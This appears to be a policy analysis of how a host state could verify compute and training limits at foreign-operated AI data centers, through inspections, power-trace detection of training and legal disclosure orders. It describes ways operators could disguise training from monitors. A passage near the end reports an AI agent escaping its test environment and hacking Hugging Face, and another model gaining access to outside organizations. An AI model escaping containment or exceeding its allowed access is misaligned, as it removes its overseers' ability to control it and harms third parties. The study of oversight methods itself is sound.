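Inspectors should choose racks at random from the whole site, after they arrive, so that the operator cannot guess which ones they will open. Suppose the site has 20 halls of 32 racks each, and the operator has put all its undeclared chips in one hall, which is again 5% of the racks. If inspectors save time by picking three halls at random and checking 20 racks in each, their chance of finding the discrepancy is 3 in 20, or 15%, instead of the 95% they would get from 60 racks drawn from the whole site.

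Inspectors also have to arrive unannounced. With a week's notice, an operator could replace the chips in dozens of racks or move whole racks elsewhere. Even during the visit, staff could move correctly labeled servers into halls the inspectors haven't reached, so nothing should move between halls until the inspection ends.

The third assumption is that the list of racks is complete. If inspectors sample only from the operator's list, their chance of finding an unlisted rack is zero, however many checks they do. They should first walk through every hall and number the racks themselves. Counting 640 racks is easy, but the count covers only the rooms the inspectors know about.

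### Honest mistakes in the register

A single discrepancy is weak evidence of a breach. Technicians often replace faulty servers and may forget to update the register. If an honest operator's register is wrong for 1% of its racks, and inspectors check 60 racks per visit, a host that treated every mismatch as a breach would wrongly accuse the operator in about 45% of inspections.

The host could instead allege a breach only after finding three or more mismatches among the 60 racks. This would lower the false-alarm rate to about 2%, but it would also lower the chance of catching an operator with 5% of its racks wrongly declared from 95% to 58%. An operator with 10% wrongly declared would still be caught 95% of the time. A better approach is to look at the kind of mismatch. A replacement server of the same model is a clerical error, but a newer and faster chip under an old label is hard to explain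 innocently.

Unlike repeating a satellite estimate, repeating the inspection helps because each visit draws a new random sample. Four unannounced visits a year with 15 checks each give the same 95% chance of finding a lasting 5% discrepancy as one visit with 60 checks. The host would wait longer for the result, but the operator would never know when it was safe to move equipment.

### Ruling out hidden rooms

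The best time to look for hidden rooms is before the building is finished. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants against their design drawings during construction, and a host's building inspectors could do the same at a data center. At the example site, a local firm owns the building, so the host can get the drawings without asking the operator.

Inspectors would compare the walls and floors with the drawings, then follow the power cables, coolant pipes and fiber ducts to where they end, because a secret hall needs all three. A pipe that runs into a blank wall is easy to see while the ceiling is open but very hard to see afterwards. Inspectors should photograph each stage of construction so that later visitors can tell whether someone has moved a wall.

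For buildings already running, such as the 35 projects in Thailand, inspectors can compare the inside and outside dimensions and trace every circuit from the main switchboard. They can also compare the power entering the site with the total metered at the known halls and the cooling plant. Transformers and backup batteries lose a few percent of the power, so this comparison would reveal a hidden hall of 10 MW more easily than one of 2 MW.

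None of this covers later alterations. The host could require a new survey after any major building work and treat unapproved work on the power or cooling lines as a breach in itself.

### Watching the site between inspections

An inspection shows what was in the building on the day of the visit. Between visits, the host can use seals, cameras and a record of what passes through the gate.

A seal shows that someone has opened a door, but cannot prevent it. Seals are useful on things that nobody needs to touch, such as an empty hall reserved for expansion or a disconnected power feed. They are impractical on working racks because technicians would keep breaking them for legitimate reasons. If 5% of the processors at the example site needed replacing each year, technicians would replace about 2,300, or six a day.

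Cameras at the loading docks would cause less trouble, and would reveal less about the operator's equipment than cameras in the halls. Scher and Thiergart want cameras mainly to catch chips leaving, since their concern is that a government will move declared chips to a secret site. A host with a capacity cap also has to watch for chips arriving. It can then compare its records using simple bookkeeping:

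Expected count = previous count + recorded arrivals − recorded departures

If the next inspection finds a different number, either the count was wrong or something passed the gate unrecorded.

Gate monitoring is best at catching large breaches. To add 50 MW of equipment, the operator would have to bring in about 320 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. But a single server fits in the back of a car, and a few loose chips fit in a bag. The operator also supplies the cameras' power and can block their view, so the permit should require the operator to report any interruption and allow a recount afterwards.

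### Chips that report their own location

A chip could also prove its location remotely. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the chip answers messages from servers in several places, and its response time limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometers away along the cable. An operator can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

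A distant server can therefore show roughly which region a chip is in, but not which building. A host state could locate the chip more precisely by placing its own server at or near the data center. If the chip answered within a tenth of a millisecond, it would be within about 10 kilometers of that server.

The weak point is the chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign its answers. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart conclude that location checks probably need better tamper protection than existing chips have. The checks also need either newly made chips or a second processor added to existing ones. One design for such a processor, which could also control what the chip does, might take less than two years to develop and test and could then be retrofitted.

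A host state is unlikely to get location checks working alone, because they depend on the chip manufacturers. The US government has more influence over the manufacturers, but the summary of its new chip export rule in November 2026 does not mention location checks. According to the summary, the rule relies on licenses, reporting and checks on customers. For now, a host should plan on inspections. Even a secure location check would cover only the chips enrolled in it, so it would not find undeclared ones.

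### What the US export rules add

An operator's home state, such as the United States, cannot send officials into a data center abroad without the host's permission. But unlike the host, it has power over the supply of chips and can attach conditions to it. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, on chip exports to China and Macau, requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

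*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two license requirements that matter for a host state. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026.

A company needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a license too. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

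The threshold for a significant volume is low. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centers. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold. At the example site, a tenant would cross the threshold with five of the 640 racks.

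The other requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a license, but companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if certain reporting requirements are met. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting.

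If the example site were in Thailand, its American operator could therefore receive chips without this license, but the shipments would have to be reported. In Australia, which is not on the list, neither the license nor the report would be required. The rule's summary does not provide for sharing the reports with host governments, so a host should assume that it will not see them. It could require the operator to supply copies as a condition of the permit.

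The host has its own reason to want this information. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The Bureau has the export records and the host controls access to the building, so both could benefit from exchanging shipment lists for inspection results. But the host cannot count on this exchange, because the United States may want to protect an American operator's commercial secrets.

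### What a chip count leaves open

The November rule responded to a problem that counting chips would not have revealed. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). An inspector counting chips in such a data center would find nothing wrong if every chip were in its declared rack.

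The same is true of a limit on training. From a full count, the host can calculate the most computation the site could perform. With about 116,000 H100-equivalents at their theoretical peak, the example site could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the host banned only training runs larger than the site could complete in its whole permitted life, the count would be enough to show that the site could not breach the ban on its own. If the limit were lower, the same chips could be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so the host would need evidence of how the operator used them.

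## What power use reveals about training

The training limit at the example site could ban all large training runs or cap the size of any single run, for example at 10²⁶ FLOP. To check a ban, the host only needs to know what kind of work the chips are doing, but to check a cap it also needs to know how much work went into each run. Power measurements are fairly good evidence of the kind of work but poor evidence of the amount.

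### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync. Each chip processes its own share of the training data, which takes a lot of power. The chips then exchange their results so they can all update the model in the same way, and they use much less power during the exchange. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Each cycle takes about a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls at that rate. The chips also pause together while the system saves a copy of the model, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

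Estimates of the size of the swing differ. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a 50,000-chip job that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while exchanging results. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled a drop of only about 30%, based on published measurements. The frequency also varies, from 0.2 to 3 cycles per second in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the swing also appears at the substation and the grid connection, so the host can look for it without entering the site.

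Inference has no such rhythm, because users send requests at irregular times and the serving software changes the mix of requests at every step. Separate groups of servers also fluctuate independently, so their ups and downs partly cancel. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that the combined fluctuations of M independent groups grow only with √M, while the swings of chips training in step grow with the number of chips. A site with 100 independent groups uses 100 times as much power as one group but fluctuates only ten times as much.

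Grid companies have already recorded rhythms of this kind. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla 2026) describes a year-long record from Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which data center load rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds. The swings had at first looked like a grid stability problem.

### Finding training with a fast meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single power meter for a whole data center could reveal a training run. They simulated a site where one large job used 90% of the AI power and several small training jobs used the rest. The large job was either training or inference, and the method had to tell which from five minutes of readings.

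Training is harder to detect from the rhythm of its power use when that rhythm varies, as it does when chips overheat or the network gets congested. A standard test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly and 23% when it drifted more.

The authors therefore used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a changing frequency. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second is in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

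Score = (sum of strengths along the path − sum of jumps between frames) ÷ number of frames

The strength is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median for the frame. The size of a jump is the number of steps of 1/16 cycle per second that the path moves from one frame to the next. A training run scores high because its frequency stands out in every frame and moves slowly. Inference scores low because its strong frequencies are scattered, so a path that follows them has to jump.

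The method detected every run at small and moderate drift and 96% at the largest drift, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large training run. It also detected every run that used only a fifth of the AI power, which would be about 20 MW at the example site.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must cover no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. It also fell, to 32%, when each reading averaged power over a full second, because averaging largely cancels the rise and fall within a cycle. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

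A utility's ordinary billing meter is too slow to show individual training cycles. It typically records one total every 15 to 60 minutes, and even a 15-minute total covers about 900 cycles. But grid companies also have instruments for monitoring grid stability, which Cheerla says usually report 30 or 60 times a second. The host could have the grid company install one on the grid's side of the connection without the operator's consent, though it would miss any power from on-site generators.

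### Three false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window is too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 of these windows, so a compliant site would trigger about three false alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by judging the whole run instead of each window. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from a compliant site. This gives p, roughly the share of compliant windows that score at least as high. They convert p into a factor,

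e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply the factors of successive windows. The test raises an alarm only when the product passes 1,000. One unusual window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by just 5, but five such windows in a row multiply it by 3,125.

At a compliant site, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1. If the windows are also independent, the chance that the product passes 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the host watches. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15%.

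The product tends to shrink while the operator complies, so after a few months of compliance the test would be slow to detect a new training run. The host could restart the test every day, but each restart adds another 0.1% risk of a false alarm. Over a year, a compliant operator would then have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). That seems tolerable if an alarm leads to an inspection and not directly to a penalty.

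### What hiding costs the operator

These detection rates assume the operator does not try to hide its training. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding it, most of which made little difference. The strongest hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but a run spans many windows, and the run-level test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not have helped.

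Hiding training also takes extra compute. In experiments with a small language model of 30 million parameters, the strongest method needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, so a two-week training run would take about four weeks to hide. Another method needed 267% more, and the test still detected every run that used it within six hours. Kimpson and colleagues do not know whether the overhead would be as high for the largest models.

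A more serious problem is that operators have a legitimate reason to smooth out the power swings, which can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, report that Meta completely removed the swings from a large training cluster and lost less than 3% of its performance, a far smaller loss than with the methods in the simulation. A company that did this to protect the grid would also remove most of the host's evidence, without meaning to hide anything.

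Grid rules may require smoothing. Southern Company, an American utility, limits power swings between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second to 10 MW at the connection point, according to Cheerla. If all the chips at the example site worked on one run and their power dropped by 30%, the swing would be about 30 MW, so the operator would have to remove two thirds of it. In the simulation, removing half of the swing hardly affected detection, but removing 90% or more could cut detection to between 45% and 63%. A host should therefore find out what smoothing the site uses before it relies on a meter at the connection. A second meter inside the site can sometimes recover the signal, but the host needs access to the site to use one.

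The method detects any steady rhythm in power use, so an alarm does not prove that the site is training a model. Large batches of inference and the chips' own power management can also produce such a rhythm.

The larger uncertainty is that all the detection rates come from simulated data. Ko and Zhu could not compare their training model quantitatively with a real site because companies keep such measurements secret. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measurements. A host state could help fill this gap because its grid company can record the power use of real data centers.

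### Sensors closer to the chips

Studies with real hardware have measured single chips or small groups of them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power use at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model.

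Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%.

It is less clear that such a classifier would work on another operator's jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The one trained on disguised examples mistook every recording of prompt processing, a common part of inference, for training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4% of cases but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

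Kimpson tried the opposite approach, which requires no examples of training. The operator declares which jobs it will run, the inspector records the chip's current during those jobs, and a monitor flags anything that looks different. Kimpson built the monitor with one part of 23.4 hours of recordings and tested it on another. In the test, it found all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity.

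But most of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, which produced no false alarms but was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The reference recordings also have to be complete and free of undeclared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor sounded the alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Recording the reference while the chip was also training was worse, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to witness the recording, then run a known training job to check that the monitor responds. Even then, an alarm would show only that the work was undeclared.

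*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of the readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. In data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, its classifier recognized training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. On the hardest disguised cases, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%. The method could help the operator of the example site check what its tenant is doing, but it is much less useful to the host, because the operator's software passes on the readings and could change them. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring an operator would require hardware that prevents such tampering.

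| Sensor | Where it sits | Whose consent the host needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Grid connection | Grid company's | Simulated data center | At least 96% of open training found, 1% false alarms |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Supply cable of a chip | Operator's, unless the host has a right of entry | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
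| Current probe and declared jobs (Kimpson) | Supply cable of a chip | Operator's, which must also declare its jobs | One H200 | 188 of 188 hidden episodes found |
| Built-in readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | On the chip | Operator's, which also controls the data | Nine Nvidia chip models | 98.2% accuracy |

The host could put probes on a random sample of racks instead of on every chip. As with inspections, a sample of 14 racks would have a 95% chance of including at least one used by a run that occupied a fifth of the racks. Inspectors would need to move the probes from time to time. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that such a system would probably need continuous monitoring on site, so a meter at the grid connection is a more realistic place for a host to start.

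### Why energy does not show the amount of computing

Suppose the operator admits that it trains models but says every run stays below the limit. The host could try to calculate the amount of computing from the site's energy use, but the energy needed for one operation varies widely.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could do beyond what it declared without making the energy reading suspicious. They assumed that the host has a reliable meter and that the declared work really took place. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot rule out, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

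The energy a chip uses is

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the energy per operation and E₀ is the overhead, such as idle power. The meter gives only E. The value of r depends on the number format, on the data, on where in memory the data are, and on the chip's voltage. In measurements on one Nvidia A100, an older chip, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. For 16-bit arithmetic alone it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19.

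The host can object only if the site used more energy than the declared work could possibly explain, so it has to assume the highest plausible r and the highest overhead. If the true values were at the low end, the difference would be available for hidden work. Dividing this spare energy by the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation gives the energy limit:

Hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + uncertainty in E₀] ÷ r_hidden

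Hidden work also takes time on the chip. If the declared work uses a share h of the machine's capacity, only 1 − h is left. The hidden work may be able to do twice as many operations in that time by using 8-bit arithmetic, which an A100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

With the A100 measurements, the energy limit is 2.14h + 0.26 and the time limit is 2 × (1 − h), both as fractions of capacity. The energy limit rises with h and the time limit falls, so the worst case for the host is where they meet, at h = 0.42, which gives β = 1.16. The meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format.

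This figure assumes that the host has confirmed the number format of the declared work, and it combines the most favorable values for a cheating operator, which a real job may not be able to reach all at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much work they could hide on an A100 without producing a suspicious energy reading, and reached 0.41. The true value for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

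To get β down to 0.059, the host would have to rerun the declared work on its own chips and observe the clock speed and memory use of the operator's chips. There is no deployable method yet for observing these. The calculation also assumes that each hidden operation uses at least as much energy as operations in the two measured pieces of a language model, and that the overhead is that of a chip already at work.

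We can apply these values to the example site if we assume they hold equally for its newer chips. With 116,000 H100-equivalents, the site could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 30 days.

| What the host knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Also that the hidden work is 16-bit, as is usual in training | 0.66 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
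| Amount hidden in the experiment | 0.41 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| All the conditions for the lowest value | 0.059 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

In the first three cases, the host could not use the energy records to rule out a hidden run above 10²⁶ FLOP within a month. These cases are rough illustrations because Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips and did not extend the calculation to a whole site. A real meter would also record cooling and power losses, which would add to the uncertainty. Without a declaration from the operator, the host could not use β.

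### How long a forbidden run would take

The host can still calculate how quickly a site could reach the limit. Under an executive order that applied from October 2023 to January 2025, American developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so this is a natural figure to use. The time needed is

Days = 10²⁶ ÷ (N × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × u × 86,400)

where N is the number of H100-equivalents, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ is the peak 8-bit speed of an H100 in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed that training achieves in practice. The table assumes 35% utilization and that the whole site works on one run. The figure for H100s comes from Ardestani and colleagues, who estimate that 108,000 of them would fit in Meta's 150 MW data center, or 72,000 in 100 MW.

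| Chips on 100 MW | H100-equivalents | Days at 8-bit precision | Days at 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at Huawei Horinger | 48,000 | 35 | 70 |
| H100s | 72,000 | 23 | 46 |
| As at Google Omaha | 84,000 | 20 | 40 |
| As at Colossus 2 | 116,000 | 14 | 29 |

At 8-bit precision, the example site would therefore need about 20 to 35 days with the older mixes of chips, and about two weeks with the chips from Colossus 2. That is long enough for a fast meter to be useful, because the run-level test in the simulation caught most hidden runs within a day, when even the fastest site in the table would have completed about 7% of its run.

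The meter can also rule out a breach, if the operator neither hides its training nor smooths its power use. Even at its theoretical peak, the site with 116,000 H100-equivalents would need five days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the recordings show the rhythm of training for less than five days in total, no run at the site can have passed the limit. Two weeks of continuous training would be a good reason to ask for the training records. But the meter could not distinguish one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP from two consecutive legal runs of half that size.

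A ban on all large training is therefore easier to check than a FLOP limit, because any long-lasting rhythm in power use would be suspicious. The host could define the ban by power and time, for example by forbidding any synchronous job above 20 MW that lasts longer than a day. The ban would need exceptions for batch inference that shows the same pattern.

Much smaller sites can also reach the limit, given enough time. At 35% utilization and 8-bit precision, a site with about 4,600 H100-equivalents would complete 10²⁶ operations in a year. Using the same chips as Colossus 2, such a site would need only about 4 MW, too little for satellites to find it reliably. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take five and a half months.

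### Runs split across countries

A developer could also divide one training run among several countries. Suppose four sites like the example site each performed a quarter of a run of 10²⁶ operations. With the chips from Colossus 2, each site would finish its share in less than four days. Even perfect measurements by the host would show only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit.

Rahman and Tajdari discuss the same problem for developers that rent chips from several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. They cite an argument that such splitting can be detected, but only if every company can reliably recognize training on its own chips. If the sites were in different countries, the other countries would also have to recognize training reliably, and the host would have to compare records with them. If the sites worked in step, two grid companies might record the same rhythm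 at the same time. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Kimpson and colleagues tested this.

Without such an exchange, the host would have to ask the developer how large the whole run was. A host that wants to check the condition on its own should therefore limit the training done at its site, whatever the total size of the run. This limit would not stop the developer from finishing a larger model elsewhere.

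## What a host can order by law, and what can block the order

A host state can order someone to disclose the total size of a training run split across several countries, which no meter inside the host state can record. For the order to work, it has to be valid, and a legal duty to disclose the total has to bind someone within the host's reach. The host then needs an answer, a way to test it, and a penalty large enough to discourage lying.

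Suppose the host forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP at the example site, and its meter has recorded two weeks of continuous training. The host orders the operator to say which models the site trained and how much compute each one used.

| Step | What the host needs | How it can fail when models, staff and records are abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A law or permit clause that covers the run | The clause binds the operator, but a tenant did the training |
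| Person | Someone in the country who must answer | The local subsidiary employs only technicians, who cannot open the training logs |
| Order | A request that names the records and sets a deadline | A court suspends it, or the run ends before the deadline |
| Answer | The records themselves | Home-state law forbids the transfer, or staff abroad send only a summary |
| Test | Evidence from another source | The only logs are on servers the developer controls |
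| Penalty | A loss larger than the gain from lying | The fine is small, or the company has no assets in the country |

The host of a data center has an advantage when it comes to enforcement, because the operator cannot move the site. An operator that rents out 46,000 processors at an assumed $3 an hour each earns about $3.3 million a day, so suspending its permit for a month would cost it roughly $100 million. The host could impose that loss without having to collect any money from abroad.

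Companies sometimes fail to report information that the law requires, even when it is far less sensitive than training records. The EU requires data centers with a power demand of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy and water efficiency in confidence. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes compliance as low.

### Orders to the site and orders to the developer

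A host state has legal power over a data center because the site is on its territory. Building, fire and tax inspectors can commonly enter business premises without the owner's consent, and a host can give a data center inspector the same right through a law or a permit clause. The inspector could then count racks, copy documents kept in the building and question the staff on duty.

The law usually grants a right of entry for a stated purpose. A fire inspector who copied a tenant's training logs would probably exceed that purpose, and the operator could ask a court to exclude the evidence. The host therefore needs a right of entry written for checking the safety condition.

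A state's legal powers over a developer usually depend on where the developer offers its model, rather than where the chips are. A developer could therefore train a model at the example site, sell it only in other countries, and never come under the host state's law on AI models.

The host could partly close this gap by requiring the operator to put a duty to supply training records into every tenant's contract. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that data center contracts increasingly include tables showing which party must help with which compliance task. With such a duty in place, the operator could no longer claim that it had no right to the records, though it might still struggle to get them from a tenant abroad.

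### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission broad powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use these powers, through its AI Office, since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting such a model on the market there, so the Commission has someone to receive its orders.

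The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, dated July 27, 2026, sets out the powers in three articles. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company stays fully responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

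Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, directly or through independent experts, if the information is insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures from the developer, up to withdrawing or recalling the model, and can make the developer's own commitments binding.

Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to misleading answers and refused access as well as to breaches of the Act's other duties. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

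When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to the model's weights, source code, and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also order the developer to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to recognize the tests and prepare the model for them.

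None of these articles allows the Commission to search a building or seize documents. The developer must grant access itself, and the Commission can fine it for refusing. If the developer rents its chips, these orders do not bind the separate company that operates the data center.

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, though national authorities can ask it to act. An EU host state such as Ireland or Spain could inspect a data center under its own planning law, but would have to ask the Commission to question the developer under the AI Act.

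### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's firm is the EU representative of several model developers. A developer can thus meet the duty to have a representative in the EU by hiring a specialist firm. That firm must keep the model's technical documentation but has no reason to hold its training logs.

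On September 1, the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, while selected developers of the most advanced models received separate safety questions. The safety questions covered protecting models from theft, including the physical security of the infrastructure, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring after release.

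In two of the cases, models got out of control during testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents and that the AI Office judged these insufficient before sending formal requests.

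Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier threatened stronger action on September 11, saying the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. None of these accounts describes a compelled evaluation, a fine or a recall so far. The AI Office still prefers voluntary talks. The European Commission calls them a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

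Whether the Act covers a model before its release is disputed. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover pre-release testing. In the Commission's favor, developers must notify it as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, a requirement that would make little sense if the Act covered only finished models. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers would be of little use for checking a training limit, because a model that breaks the limit does so while it is still in development.

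The process can also be too slow to stop a forbidden run. The developer has at least 21 days to comment on the Commission's preliminary findings, but the example site could complete such a run in about two weeks. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, but only if the matter is urgent and there is already enough evidence to presume an infringement.

Few officials are available to test the answers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a European Commission panel of 60 outside experts, which held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control. Most individual host states would have fewer specialists.

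### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set in its implementing decree. The companies responsible must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

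The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of several size thresholds, such as one million daily users there. If the representative breaks the Act, the law treats the breach as the company's own. The safety duties probably don't cover a company that only rents out chips, because they are aimed at those who develop AI or offer services based on it.

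The Korean Act includes a right of entry, which the EU's rules on general-purpose models do not. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents or send officials into the company's offices to examine its records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. Officials could also use the right of entry at a Korean data center run by the developer.

The penalties are much weaker. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which the example site would earn in about nine minutes. As enacted, the Act allows fines only for failing to tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. It provides no fine for giving the ministry's investigators a misleading answer. The government also promised at the launch to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving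 deaths or human rights violations, and to impose no fines for at least a year, so the first fines could come in January 2027 at the earliest.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, has no fines. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and the government can study harmful cases and give guidance. A host with a law like this would have to put any information duties and penalties into the permit.

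### Legal obstacles to an answer

An operator may be unable to obey the host without breaking the law at home. US law generally forbids American providers to give a foreign government the content of their customers' communications. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows exceptions for countries that have an agreement with the United States, including Britain and Australia, but only for investigating serious crime, which would not normally cover checking a siting condition. Chats with an AI model may count as protected communications, but records of the operator's own training runs should not, so a host can avoid much of this conflict by asking only for the amount of computing, dates and model names.

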